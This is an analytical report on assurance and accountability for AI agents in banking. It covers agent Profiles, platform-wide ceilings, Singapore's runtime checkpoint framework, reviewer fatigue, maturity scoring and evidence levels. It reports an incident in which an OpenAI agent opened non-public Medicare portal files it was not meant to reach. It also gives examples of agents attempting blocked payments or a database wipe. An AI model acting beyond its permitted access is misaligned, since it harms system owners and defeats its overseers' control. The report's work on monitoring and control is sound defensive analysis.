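The Profile turns this into a claim about one deployment. The agent works at tier T2, where a person approves every material action. It may read, analyse, draft and write to internal systems. It may not move money or contact anyone outside the bank at all, which is stricter than the governance rule. The bank has tested this claim itself.

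The agent's credential refers to the Profile, so the payments platform can confirm which deployment is calling and what it may do. When the agent tries to move funds, the control plane blocks the call and logs the attempt. Later, the vendor releases a new version of the model. The Profile lists this change as one that invalidates it, so the bank suspends the Profile until somebody repeats the tests. The governance committee sees the suspension the same day.

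Two of these steps need more care than the example suggests. The first is the blocked call. The control worked, but the agent attempted something the Profile prohibits, and the money-laundering example counts such an attempt as a failure. Hsu and colleagues don't specify how the attempt affects this Profile, so somebody outside the platform team should decide whether the agent may keep running.

The second is the model update. The bank can suspend the Profile the same day only if it learns of the update that day. If the vendor changes the model without changing its name or version number, nothing in the bank's records will match the list. The bank could require notice in its contract and run a fixed set of test cases every day to look for unexplained changes in behaviour.

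### Singapore's runtime checkpoint

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, joined financial institutions and technology companies in publishing Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a model for the runtime layer. SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the aim is to block any action unless the agent has declared it and the checkpoint has authorised and assessed it.

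According to Hsu and colleagues, the checkpoint examines the agent's identity, its delegated authority, the institution's controls and its risk thresholds. A "disposition engine" determines what happens to the action, and a tamper-evident log keeps the record. Fintech News Singapore adds that the framework is for agents that can act on their own, such as by initiating payments or approving credit, and covers when to ask for human review.

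Charltons Quantum's commentary *Singapore* groups the safeguards into four classes. Policy-bound execution makes actions outside the agent's mandate unavailable. Real-time validation checks each proposed action against current limits. Auditability preserves the record from proposal to execution. Interoperability lets the checkpoints work across different vendors' systems, which Sure's shared layer would need. Companies have applied SAFR to payments and treasury work, wealth management, and drafting material for clients. Payments are the hardest of these for a checkpoint to handle, since agents in the other two areas mostly assess documents or draft text.

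SAFR has no regulatory force. Baker McKenzie notes that it is neither guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate future guidance or expectations. Charltons Quantum still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because earlier MAS frameworks also started as voluntary, but this advice rests on a commentator's forecast.

Charltons Quantum also describes SAFR's audit trail as the evidence of compliance. The checkpoint would therefore both make the decisions and supply the record that others use to judge them. Even a tamper-evident log can contain entries that were wrong when written, so a bank that adopted SAFR would still need somebody else to test the checkpoint.

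### A ceiling that every hosted agent inherits

Hundreds of agents on one platform may rely on the same checkpoint, so testing it again for each agent would be wasteful. Hsu and colleagues see two further reasons to treat these agents differently from others: staff can create and change them much faster, and the platform largely determines what each one can reach. But an ordinary Profile for the whole platform would be too broad to be meaningful, because the platform has no fixed domain and its agents select their tools session by session.

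Their answer is a Platform Baseline Profile, which claims only a ceiling. Their wording can be condensed into three conditions that must hold for every session s on the platform:

T(s) ≤ T*, A(s) ⊆ A*, R(s) ⊆ R*(s)

Here T(s) is the agent's actual autonomy in the session, A(s) is the set of action classes it can reach, and R(s) is the data it can reach. T* and A* are the platform's limits on autonomy and action classes, and R*(s) is the data authorised for that session. An agent may exceed T* only by passing a stated gate, such as an approval. The software must make every action class outside A* unavailable, because a written ban is not enough. The platform must also keep an unalterable record of what each session could do.

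The claim covers every session, so a single counterexample refutes it. It covers only containment, so an agent could stay below the ceiling all year and still write useless memos.

A platform needs six properties to carry such a Profile. Hsu and colleagues intend them to serve as test targets, and the tests below are examples of how that might work:

| Required property | A possible test |
|---|---|
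| An autonomy ceiling in software, with a defined gate for going above it | Configure an agent to act without approval on a platform whose ceiling is T2 |
| A closed, versioned registry of skills and tools, with standards for admission | Have an agent call a tool that is not in the registry |
| Permissions worked out and unalterably recorded for each session | Compare the record with what the agent's credentials allow, then try to edit it |
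| Technical separation of data between contexts | Put a marked record in one customer's file and try to retrieve it while working on another's |
| Version control over the technical components | Pick a session from last month and identify every version it used |
| A map of which Profiles depend on which components | Change one skill and see whether the right Profiles, and only those, lose their validity |

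Suppose the money-laundering alert agent runs on this platform. It keeps its own Profile, which now also records the exact version of the Platform Baseline Profile it relies on. The platform's controls become part of the agent's control envelope, though the agent may have tighter limits than the platform. The bank still has to show separately that the agent recognises when something is outside its domain and does not invent facts.

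Now suppose a marketing agent on the same platform retrieves records it has no authority to see. The alert agent's Profile also becomes void, even though the alert agent did nothing wrong. That Profile relied on a control that was supposed to hold in every session, and the bank now knows of a session in which it failed. Until somebody finds the cause, the bank cannot tell whether the alert agent could have done the same.

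This reasoning is sound, but it gives the platform team, who are best placed to notice a breach, a strong reason to decide that it wasn't one. If 400 agents depend on the platform, reporting one stray query invalidates 400 Profiles, and Hsu and colleagues make no exception for minor breaches. One remedy would be to let the assurance layer classify breaches and to agree in advance which agents may keep running, perhaps with fewer permissions, while that layer investigates.

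A material change to the platform voids the Platform Baseline Profile and every Profile that depends on it, but the sixth property is meant to limit an update's effects to the Profiles that directly depend on the changed component. These rules are compatible only if everyone agrees on which changes are material. On a platform that changes every week, a strict definition of "material" would leave the bank without a valid Profile much of the time, while a loose one would let important changes through untested.

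### What inheritance saves and what it puts at risk

Inheritance can reduce costs because an independent assessor can verify the platform once, and that result covers the shared controls for every agent on it. Software can then generate a basic Profile for each agent, largely from the platform's settings, and the bank can pay for further tests where the risk justifies them. Hsu and colleagues argue that this makes it affordable to profile many agents, but they give no cost figures.

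Testing the platform once, instead of fully testing every agent, could save a lot of time. In a hypothetical example, if a full test of one agent's controls takes ten working days, testing 400 agents takes 4,000 days. If testing the platform takes 100 days and checking each agent's settings takes half a day, the total is 300 days.

The risk is that the agents now fail together. Suppose any set of controls has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the bank's 400 agents had separate controls that failed independently, about four agents would be affected in an average year. There would be a 98% chance that at least one agent was affected, but practically no chance that all 400 were. With one shared set of controls, there would be no serious fault in 99 years out of 100 on average, but in the remaining year all 400 agents would be affected. The average is still four agents a year,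 but a bank that can cope with four affected agents may not be able to cope with 400 at once.

The comparison assumes that a shared control is as likely to fail as a separate one. A shared control may well be safer, because the bank can use some of the 3,700 days it saves to test the control more thoroughly. Inheritance is therefore worthwhile if the bank does this extra testing. The bank should also set a limit outside the platform for its most dangerous agents. For example, the payment system could cap what an agent's account can send, and the cap would still work if the platform failed.

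Hsu and colleagues describe adversarial testing of platform-based agents at scale as an unsolved methodological problem. An assessor cannot test every combination of agent, tool and user, so passing the tests is evidence for a claim about every session but does not prove it.

### When one fault defeats both layers

The assurance layer is supposed to catch the platform's mistakes, but it usually relies on records the platform produces. In AAGATE, the compliance agent reads the gateway's events. Hsu and colleagues call the control plane the natural source of the operational evidence that a Profile cites.

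Suppose a software update makes a bank's control plane treat people who may view payments as people who may approve them. A clerk who may only view payments approves one of $75,000. The control plane allows it and records that an authorised approver consented. An auditor who reads the record finds nothing wrong, and a replay gives the same result because it uses the same faulty code. The monthly report also shows no violations, so a single fault has defeated the bank's control, audit and report.

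A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that a control fails, s the share of those failures that also make the log wrong, and q the chance that a checker misses a failure that the log shows correctly. If the checker has only the log, the chance of an undetected failure is

U = p × [s + (1 − s) × q]

As an invented example, suppose p is 2%, s is 25% and q is 10%, which makes U 0.65%. A perfect checker, who misses nothing in the log, would lower U only to 0.5%. If the original checker instead used outside records that did not share the platform's faults, s would in effect be zero and U would fall to 0.2%. Under the formula, reading the platform's logs more carefully can never bring U below p × s.

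Putting the checkers in a separate department does not change s, and neither does hiring an outside firm that receives an export of the same log. In Hsu and colleagues' most independent level of checking, an outside assessor runs the tests, but everything else stays the same, including the testing software. This guards against a bank that wants to make its results look good, but any blind spot in the testing software would remain.

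In a closely related open research question, Hsu and colleagues ask whether the record of a session's configuration can reliably show afterwards which permissions and safeguards were in effect. The whole system of inheritance depends on the answer, because that record makes the platform's claim auditable.

### What an outside checker should collect

The last section described how a bank statement can reveal a payment that the agent's log left out. The same approach works for the platform's other records:

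| What the platform supplies | What the checker collects separately | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Its registry of agents | Active credentials from the identity provider, cloud bills and network traffic | An agent that nobody registered |
| Its record of a session's permissions | The permissions that the target system actually grants | An agent that can do more than the record shows |
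| Its log of actions | Records from the bank, mail gateway or other destination | An action that is missing from the log or wrongly described |
| The approvals it recorded | Confirmation from a sample of the approvers | An approval that the named person never gave |
| The policy it says is in force | A copy or hash of the policy from the running system | A live rule that differs from the approved one |
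| Its count of blocked attempts | The results of the checker's own unannounced attempts | A control that fails, or a log that drops entries |

The checker should get these records directly from whoever keeps them. If the platform team downloads the bank statement and passes it on, an incomplete download could omit the payment the checker is looking for. The checker has to start from the bank's list when matching the two sets of records by the transaction number in Koch and Wellbrock's evidence bundle, because a payment the platform did not report will be missing from the platform's list.

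The checker can also use unannounced attempts to measure how complete the log is. If the checker submits 300 forbidden requests at random times and all of them appear in the log, the checker can be 95% confident that the log misses fewer than about 1% of such requests. This holds only if the platform treats the checker's requests like any others. The test is also unlikely to detect a fault that affects only one kind of request, such as payments in a foreign currency, unless the checker includes some of those.

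Some of this access is expensive or risky. An assessor who can read bank records, staff directories and network traffic holds credentials that attackers would want, and some of the records contain customers' personal data. Temporary, read-only access to a sample would often be enough. For low-risk agents, such as one that summarises public help pages, the only check worth doing may be an occasional comparison of the registry with the list of active credentials.

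### Dividing the duties

None of these frameworks gives a complete division of the everyday duties, but the argument so far suggests one. The platform should approve or block each action, because only the platform can do so in time. If the assurance layer also had to approve individual payments, it would become one more control, and somebody else would have to check it.

When an incident occurs, the platform should stop the agent at once, without waiting for an investigation. The assurance layer should then establish what happened, because the platform team might otherwise be investigating its own mistake. The assurance layer should also confirm the repair before the agent restarts.

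Neither layer should give the final sign-off on a deployment. The platform team would be approving its own work, and an assurance team that had approved an agent would find it harder to report later that the approval was a mistake. In Hsu and colleagues' paper, a named owner issues and signs the Profile. The same person could sign off the deployment after reading the assurance layer's findings.

| Duty | Agent platform | Assurance layer |
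|---|---|---|
| Identity | Gives each agent its own identity and credentials, and withdraws them when the agent retires | Compares active credentials with the registry, and looks for shared or abandoned logins |
| Permission checks | Allows, blocks or escalates each action before it takes effect | Attempts forbidden actions, including by routes that avoid the control |
| Logging | Records each request, decision and result | Compares the log with outside records, and keeps a copy that platform staff cannot alter |
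| Testing | Tests its controls before each release | Designs its own tests, and repeats them after important changes |
| Incident response | Stops the agent and preserves the evidence | Investigates the cause, decides which Profiles are void, and checks the repair |
| Sign-off | Confirms which settings are in force | Reports what the evidence supports; the named owner signs |

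## Who is accountable for what an agent does?

A company can divide the work on an agent sensibly between its platform and assurance teams and still have nobody accountable for harm the agent causes. CAGE-1 might not reveal this, because none of its twelve dimensions scores accountability.

Sure covers accountability in only two places. One of the five barriers to trust is the ownership of bad outcomes, and the Agent System Card names a business owner. The company appoints this owner in the first month of Sure's 90-day plan.

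Sure proposes to lower the barriers with controls, receipts, replays and Prebind Assurance. These help to establish what happened, but they aren't sufficient because none puts a person in charge. The "responsible control" included in the evidence for a blocked action is software. The System Card names a person, but they may have left the company or may have no power to stop the agent. On Sure's scale of deployment readiness, human users "remain fully responsible for execution" at Level 1, where an agent only retrieves and summarises information. Sure doesn't specify who is responsible at the two highest levels, where the agent acts by itself and the answer is less obvious.

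A company could close much of this gap by making ownership a pass-or-fail condition. Its agent platform could block any agent whose owner has left or has not recently confirmed the role. An evaluator would then check that the owner can stop the agent, is told about its failures and has a deputy. The Profile covers part of this, because a named owner must sign it, and Hsu and colleagues list a change of owner among the changes that ordinarily void it. They do not specify what powers the owner must have over the agent.

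### Cause, authority, ownership and liability

Someone who asks who is accountable for an agent's action may want to know what caused it, who authorised it, who has to deal with it or who is legally liable. An example in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report on agents that interact, shows how much the answers can differ. The Gradient Institute prepared the report for an Australian government department.

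In the example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days. Meanwhile, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and closes a deal above $10,000.

| Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
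| **Cause:** Whose actions produced the outcome? | The agent closed the deal. The manager's original mistake and a system that checked the limit only once also contributed. |
| **Authority:** Who could permit it? | The manager, who had withdrawn permission for anything above $10,000 |
| **Ownership:** Who has to explain it and put it right? | Whoever the company appointed. The example names nobody. |
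| **Legal liability:** Who must pay or face a penalty? | This depends on the contract and the law. In practice, the company would have to use the marketplace's dispute process. |

An owner may therefore have to answer for a purchase that she neither caused nor authorised, and for which she is not personally liable. That is reasonable if she could have had the agent's checks tested and can now stop the agent, but without those powers her role only gives others someone to blame.

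Confusing these questions can lead an investigation to the wrong person. In the $180 boots refund, the login belonged to a supervisor who knew nothing about it. The login shows whose authority the agent used, but not who decided to let the agent use it.

The frameworks can help a company with the first three questions. Good records and a named owner may also provide evidence in a legal dispute, but they do not determine who is liable.

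### How Singapore's framework allocates responsibility

Under Singapore's framework, organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee those agents remain accountable for what the agents do. IMDA divides the work among the deployer, its suppliers and its users. Version 1.5 distinguishes companies that provide agent platforms from those that build agent systems on them, though one company may have several roles.

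| Party | Responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Model developers, platform providers, system developers and tool providers | Whatever their contracts with the deployer specify, for example on security, performance and data protection |
| The deploying organisation | Remains accountable, allocates duties and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Its leaders | Set the permitted uses, limits on data access and procedures for escalation |
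| Its product teams | Design, build, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it |
| Its cybersecurity teams | Set basic safeguards, look for weaknesses and respond to incidents |
| Staff who use the agent | Follow the policies, attend training and report problems promptly |
| Outside users | Take on responsibilities that the deployer must explain to them, along with enough information to hold it accountable |

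There are good reasons to hold the deployer accountable. It chose the agent's task, tools and permissions, and a customer who suffers a loss should not have to work out which of several suppliers made the mistake.

The deployer cannot see inside the model or control what its developer changes. IMDA advises organisations to settle obligations by contract and to ask suppliers for disclosures, logs and security features. Where gaps remain, it advises them to reconsider the deployment, look for another supplier or give the agent less access. A small shop can limit the agent's access, but it is unlikely to get a performance guarantee from a large model developer. The framework therefore identifies whom the customer should approach, but not how the shop and the developer should share the cost of a faulty model.

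Each company also needs to add its own detail to the internal division of duties. For example, cybersecurity teams respond to incidents, but a thousand mistaken refunds may not look like a security incident to anyone, so the company would need to decide beforehand who handles them.

PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, divides responsibility for agents that draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and for making sure that people oversee the system. A risk team advises on controls, the development team builds the system and watches for model changes, and the staff who use the drafts check and approve them. If the agents invented a figure and a reviewer missed it, the firm could examine the safeguards and the review separately, while the use case owner remained accountable for the system.

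### Delegation within and between organisations

Assigning ownership beforehand matters even more when several agents contribute to a result. Reid and colleagues give three reasons investigators may fail to find the cause. The records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find even in complete records, or there may be no decisive step because several reasonable actions combined to do harm. Better logs help with the first two problems but not the third. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that it does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor.

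Investigators can also identify the agent but fail to connect it to a person. This happens when agents share a login, when an agent works for several people without recording whose task it is doing, or when the company never linked the agent's identity to an owner. IMDA allows an agent's identity to be tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. That works only if someone can follow the chain of supervising agents to a person who can act.

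Delegation adds the risk of a "confused deputy". An agent that may not see salaries could ask the payroll agent for them, and the payroll agent might treat the request as legitimate because it came from a colleague's system. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing an agent's authority each time it delegates a task, and checking that authority again before every privileged action. Together, these two measures amount to a simple rule for a chain of n agents:

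action x may go ahead at time t only if x ∈ A₀(t) ∩ A₁(t) ∩ … ∩ Aₙ(t)

Here A₀(t) is the set of actions that the person who started the task can authorise at time t, and A₁(t) to Aₙ(t) are the sets of actions that each agent in the chain may carry out. If the hardware deal was for $15,000, it satisfied this rule on the first day. The manager then lowered the limit before the agent closed the deal, so A₀ no longer included the purchase, and checking the rule again at that point would have stopped it.

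Similarly, if an owner shuts down a supervising agent, the agents it created may keep working without anyone overseeing them. Reid and colleagues suggest that the supervising agent pass the shutdown signal on to these agents, and that time limits stop any that miss it.

All these measures are feasible when one organisation governs every agent, but when several organisations share a marketplace, each can see only its own records. Reid and colleagues propose three shared foundations: identities that can be traced to a verifiable person or organisation, a log that reveals tampering, and signed records from each participant. A signature makes it harder for a participant to change its account later, though it does not prove that an action happened. The marketplace could also require a cooling-off period, which would give the manager in the hardware example time to cancel.

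On the open internet, no authority can make every agent carry an identity. Reid and colleagues cite research on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where investigators could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. A company can choose to identify its own agents, but it cannot force the agents they meet to identify themselves.

Reid and colleagues found from published research and conversations with industry that organisations rarely connect agents across business functions on purpose. Their measures for shared marketplaces are therefore mostly preparation for systems that companies have not yet built.

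### When does a human approval count?

Many organisations rely on human approval to keep an agent accountable. IMDA recommends it for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. The Profile also uses approval to distinguish tier T2, where a person approves every material action after seeing which specific resource it will affect, from T3, where the agent asks only when it needs help.

Hsu and colleagues classify a deployment by what its reviewers do, because the software's settings can't establish which tier applies. A person who clicks "approve" without reading produces the same log entry as one who checks every detail. The deployment counts as T2 if reviewers take time over approvals, sometimes edit the agent's proposals and sometimes reject them, and as T3 if they consistently accept by reflex.

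If the analysts who review the bank's money-laundering alerts began to approve without thinking, the bank would have handed the decisions to the agent without anyone choosing to, and the bank's claim to operate at T2 would be false.

The bank could restore proper review or have the deployment evaluated at T3. An evaluator at T3 would assess the agent's handover to a person: whether the agent asks for help at the right moments, how long the person takes to gain competent control, and what the agent does until then.

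The distinction also affects who should answer for a mistake, because the log records the analyst as the approver. Suppose she receives 400 alerts in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, she has time for only 80. It would be unfair to blame her for not examining the other 320. The manager who set her workload and the owner who relied on her approvals are more accountable.

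Reid and colleagues propose a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Low-risk, reversible actions could go through automated checks, leaving reviewers more time for the rest. IMDA adds that the system should deny an action by default if the people who approve it are unreachable.

Asking for approval less often also has drawbacks. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. It can read files without approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command looks suspicious. These rules should reduce fatigue, but one approval may cover a hundred later commands that nobody sees. Under the Profile's definition, such a deployment would qualify for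 T2 only if none of those commands was material.

### How to tell whether reviewers are paying attention

Concern about human supervisors is much older than AI agents. Hsu and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, later experiments on complacency, and research on drivers whom an automated car asks to take over. They conclude that people who monitor a competent system tend to become slower, less engaged and more likely to approve by reflex. They do not use this research to estimate how many errors a reviewer of AI agents would miss. Instead, they propose that each organisation collect evidence about its own reviewers:

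| Evidence | Possible sign of reflexive approval | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approve | Most approvals take a few seconds | The cases are simple or the reviewer is experienced |
| Edit rate | Reviewers almost never change a proposal | The agent's drafts are good |
| Rejection rate | Reviewers reject almost nothing | The agent is rarely wrong |
| Planted errors | Reviewers approve proposals that the testers know are wrong | The planted errors are harder to spot than real ones |

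The evaluator would also check whether the approval screen shows what the action will affect and what the consequences will be, and would examine a sample of reviews for quality.

A rejection rate is especially easy to misread. Let e be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, d the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct proposals that she rejects by mistake. The rejection rate is

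R = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Suppose one agent is wrong 1% of the time and its reviewer catches 90% of the errors. Another agent is wrong 9% of the time and its reviewer catches only 10%. If neither reviewer rejects any correct proposals, both reject 0.9% of proposals. But out of 10,000 proposals, the first reviewer lets 10 errors through and the second lets through 810.

Planted errors can separate these cases because they measure d directly. Hsu and colleagues describe habituation testing, in which testers insert harmless but materially wrong proposals into the reviewer's normal work. If the reviewer approves one, the software blocks it before it takes effect. Reid and colleagues suggest a similar test with past cases. Experts first take plenty of time to establish the right answers, and testers then see what reviewers catch at their normal pace.

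Measuring a reviewer's error-detection rate reliably takes many planted errors. If she catches 18 out of 20, her measured rate is 90%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. She would have to catch about 59 in a row before the tester could be 95% confident that she catches at least 95%. Combining results from a team produces enough data sooner, though it can hide one person who approves everything. IMDA suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

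The tests may also change the behaviour they measure. If one real proposal in 1,000 is wrong but testers plant an error in one of every 20, reviewers will find mistakes regularly and may stay alert as a result. That makes planted errors a useful control as well as a test, but the measured rate at which reviewers catch errors may not last once the tests stop. Hsu and colleagues' open research questions include whether these tests predict how people handle unusual cases in real operations.

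Hsu and colleagues do not set a minimum approval time or catch rate for T2. They say any such thresholds need validation in the field, and that reviewers need protection from punitive use of the results. Without that protection, a reviewer who would lose her bonus for missing a planted error may reject every doubtful proposal, and her high rejection rate will look like diligence.

### The Medicare portal

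In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. During an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to find information about public spending on medicine, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. The agent did access aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Australia's deputy prime minister described the impact as relatively minor.

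The government objected to the delay as well as the access. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this during a review of its models' behaviour |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal |
| 15 September | Services Australia informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which is now helping with the investigation |
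| 24 September | The government makes the incident public |

OpenAI took 54 days to discover the access and another 30 to report it. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", and it sent the notice to a public mailbox for disclosures. The prime minister said the investigation would also consider why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported that emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

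If both organisations had adopted the frameworks beforehand, some questions of ownership would have had an answer, but the most important questions about notification would not:

| Question | What the frameworks offer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who at OpenAI answers for the agent? | CAGE-1's System Card and the Profile would each name an owner | Sure suggests that a research prototype may not need all the documents, and Hsu and colleagues designed the Profile for financial services |
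| Can the portal's operator tell whose agent is visiting? | Reid and colleagues propose that agents identify themselves to websites | Identification is voluntary, and somebody has to look at the records |
| When must the owner report an incident? | Sure includes incident handling among the controls, and Reid and colleagues propose mandatory reporting among organisations that share an agreement | The frameworks set no deadline for telling an outsider |
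| Who should receive the report? | A joint incident plan could name contacts on both sides | A website and an uninvited agent usually have no joint plan |
| Who is legally liable? | The frameworks do not decide this | A government taskforce is considering whether anyone broke the law |

The first row shows a risk in exempting experiments. CAGE-1's lowest readiness level covers experimental agents that stay in a sandbox and have no access to live systems. An agent that can reach live websites does not fit that description, even if its developers consider the work a test. The people it may affect outside the company need an accountable owner as much as they would with a finished product.

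A deadline would also need a clear starting point. If the two organisations had agreed on notice within 72 hours of OpenAI discovering the access, the notice would have been due on 14 August. If the 72 hours began only when OpenAI finished confirming the facts, a notice on 10 September might have been on time. A better rule would require a short warning soon after discovery and a full account later, so that the website's operator would know about the access while the company investigated.

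A reporting deadline would not have helped during the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet discovered the access. For that period, the useful questions are who was responsible for reviewing the agent's actions during the test and who was responsible for watching the portal. Each organisation could have assigned its own responsibility in advance, without any agreement with the other.

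## How are results scored, who checks them and how long do they hold?

The owner who signs off on an agent usually works from a summary of its test results. The summary can mislead her if an average hides a serious failure, if it relies on the vendor's unverified claims, or if the agent has changed since it was tested.

### CAGE-1's maturity levels

Sure has the evaluator give each of CAGE-1's dimensions a maturity level from 0 to 4. A separate scale, also numbered 0 to 4, rates the readiness of the whole agent. The two are easy to confuse:

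| Number | Maturity of one dimension | Readiness of the whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncontrolled: the behaviour is absent, unknown or unmanaged | Experimental: the agent stays in a sandbox |
| 1 | Manual: it depends on people | Assisted: the agent finds and summarises information but cannot act |
| 2 | Defined: it is documented but not consistently automated | Supervised: the agent prepares actions for a person to approve |
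| 3 | Enforced: software enforces it while the agent runs | Controlled: the agent carries out limited actions within set boundaries |
| 4 | Assured: it is enforced, monitored, evidenced and replayable | Assured: the agent carries out approved workflows, with receipts, replay and periodic review |

Sure's main rule uses the maturity scale. Before an agent goes into production, it should reach level 3 or 4 on every high-risk dimension. If H is the set of high-risk dimensions and sᵢ is the score on dimension i, the rule is

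sᵢ ≥ 3 for every i in H

Sure does not list the dimensions in H, because they depend on what the agent can do. Tool safety matters a lot for an agent that sends payments but very little for one that summarises public help pages. The company should choose H before it scores anything. Otherwise, a team whose agent gets a 2 for memory could decide that memory was never a high risk.

The order of the lower levels is questionable. An accountant who carefully checks every payment is a manual control, which is level 1. A written payment policy that everyone ignores could count as level 2, even though the accountant would stop more bad payments. The scale also fits human oversight poorly, because software can make an agent wait for approval but cannot make the approver read the request.

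### What an average hides

In Sure's example of a $75,000 payment that lacks an approval, seven of the twelve dimensions have scores. Sure does not combine them, but the calculation is easy:

| | Without CAGE-1's controls | With the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 |
| Mean | 1.57 | 3.86 |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 |

The final decision on an agent is supposed to depend on "risk-adjusted maturity scores", but Sure gives no formula for adjusting or combining them. How the scores are combined hardly matters in this example, because their mean and minimum both rise by at least two levels.

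The five missing scores matter more. Depending on their values, the mean with the controls across all twelve dimensions could be anywhere from 2.25 to 3.92, and the minimum anything from 0 to 3. One of the five is human oversight, which is surely a high-risk dimension for an agent that sends payments. The example therefore doesn't show that the agent is ready for production, even if every score in it is right.

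A mean score can hide a failure. In an invented example, agent A scores 4 on eleven dimensions and 0 on identity and authority, because it acts under whatever login it finds. Agent B scores 3 on all twelve. A's mean is 3.67 and B's is 3.00, so a manager ranking them by mean would choose the agent that nobody can keep within its authority.

Giving the important dimension more weight may not help. If the identity and authority dimension counted three times as much as any other, A's mean would be 44 ÷ 14, or 3.14, which is still higher than B's. A mean also treats the step from "uncontrolled" to "manual" as equal to the step from "enforced" to "assured", and the definitions don't support that.

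The minimum reveals A's problem, since A gets 0 and B gets 3. But an agent with one 0 and an agent with twelve 0s have the same minimum, though the second needs far more work. A company can use the minimum to detect a problem, but it needs the full list of scores to plan repairs.

### Floors

The Profile avoids this problem with pass-or-fail floors, which evaluators check before calculating any graded result. If an agent fails a safety floor, the bank cannot issue a Profile, however well the agent performs on average.

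Hsu and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent as well as the money-laundering alert agent. The coding agent may write code and propose changes, but a person must approve any change before it is merged into the main code. During the tests, the agent must not attempt a catastrophic action or leave a tool in an unrecoverable state. It must also recognise the edge of its domain often enough to meet a set threshold. If it completed 96% of its tasks but once tried to wipe a live database, it would get no Profile.

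Hsu and colleagues want evaluators to report results such as task success over repeated runs, consistency when equivalent requests are worded differently, and how often the agent attempts prohibited actions. They do not combine these into an overall score.

Sure's rule for high-risk dimensions works much like a set of floors, except that a maturity level of 3 depends partly on the evaluator's judgement, while a tester can count attempts to wipe a database.

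A floor that permits no failures needs a fixed number of runs. Suppose an agent attempts a prohibited action in one run out of 200, on average:

| Independent test runs | Chance that the agent passes |
|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 600 | 5% |

A bank that tests less is more likely to pass. Hsu and colleagues want test plans to state the number of runs and want banks to set the floors before testing, which would at least prevent a bank from stopping early while it had no failures. They list how many runs are enough as an open research question. Their examples also leave blank the threshold for recognising the edge of the domain. One bank could set it at 80% and another at 99%, and both could report a pass.

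### How good is the control, and how good is the evidence?

A payment limit may work perfectly even if the only evidence for it is a screenshot of the settings, but the company still needs better evidence. If an outside firm tries a thousand times to exceed another limit and succeeds 4% of the time, the evidence is excellent and the company needs a better control.

CAGE-1's maturity scale mixes the two. To move from level 3 to level 4, a company adds monitoring, evidence and replay to a control that software already enforces. The scale has no obvious place for a control that thorough testing has shown to be unreliable.

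Hsu and colleagues label every important entry in a Profile with its source. The label shows whether someone measured the entry, checked it against the agent's actual configuration, took it from a signed document, or simply attested to it. An entry may also be absent. If a bank's policy gives an agent read-only access but the agent's login can also change records, the Profile must show the conflict.

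The Profile also has three levels for the evidence as a whole:

| Level | What happens | What the bank can claim | What it cannot claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Asserted | Software compiles the bank's documents and settings, and a named owner attests to them. Nobody runs the agent. | "This is what we believe we have deployed" | That anyone has tested it |
| 2: Validated | The bank tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the tested conditions | That the testers were independent |
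| 3: Verified | A qualified outside assessor runs the tests in the bank's environment and signs a report | The same, with testing by somebody else | That the results are comparable with another bank's |

These levels are unrelated to CAGE-1's levels. An agent could be at level 3 for tool safety under CAGE-1 because software enforces the limits, but have only a Level 1 Profile because nobody has tested those limits.

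The levels do not rank agents by performance. A Level 3 Profile might report that an agent gets 80% of its cases right, while a Level 2 Profile reports 95% for another agent. At Level 1, a reader should treat any floor on the agent's behaviour as untested.

A bank can have different levels of evidence for the autonomy tier (T), domain (O), action classes (A) and control envelope (C). The headline level is the lowest of the four:

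L = min{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C}

For example, a bank might pay an assessor to test the alert agent's actions and controls, run its own tests of the domain, and offer only a setting that requires an analyst's approval as evidence for the autonomy tier. The autonomy tier is then at Level 1, the domain at Level 2, and the actions and controls at Level 3, so the headline is Level 1. This prevents the bank from advertising the agent as independently verified when nobody has checked whether analysts read what they approve, though it seems harsh on a bank that has paid for outside tests. The Profile still shows all four levels, so a business partner interested mainly in the agent's actions can see that an outsider tested them.

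A better assessor would still need the bank's own records on the autonomy tier. Hsu and colleagues note that approval logs from the actual deployment are essential even at the highest level.

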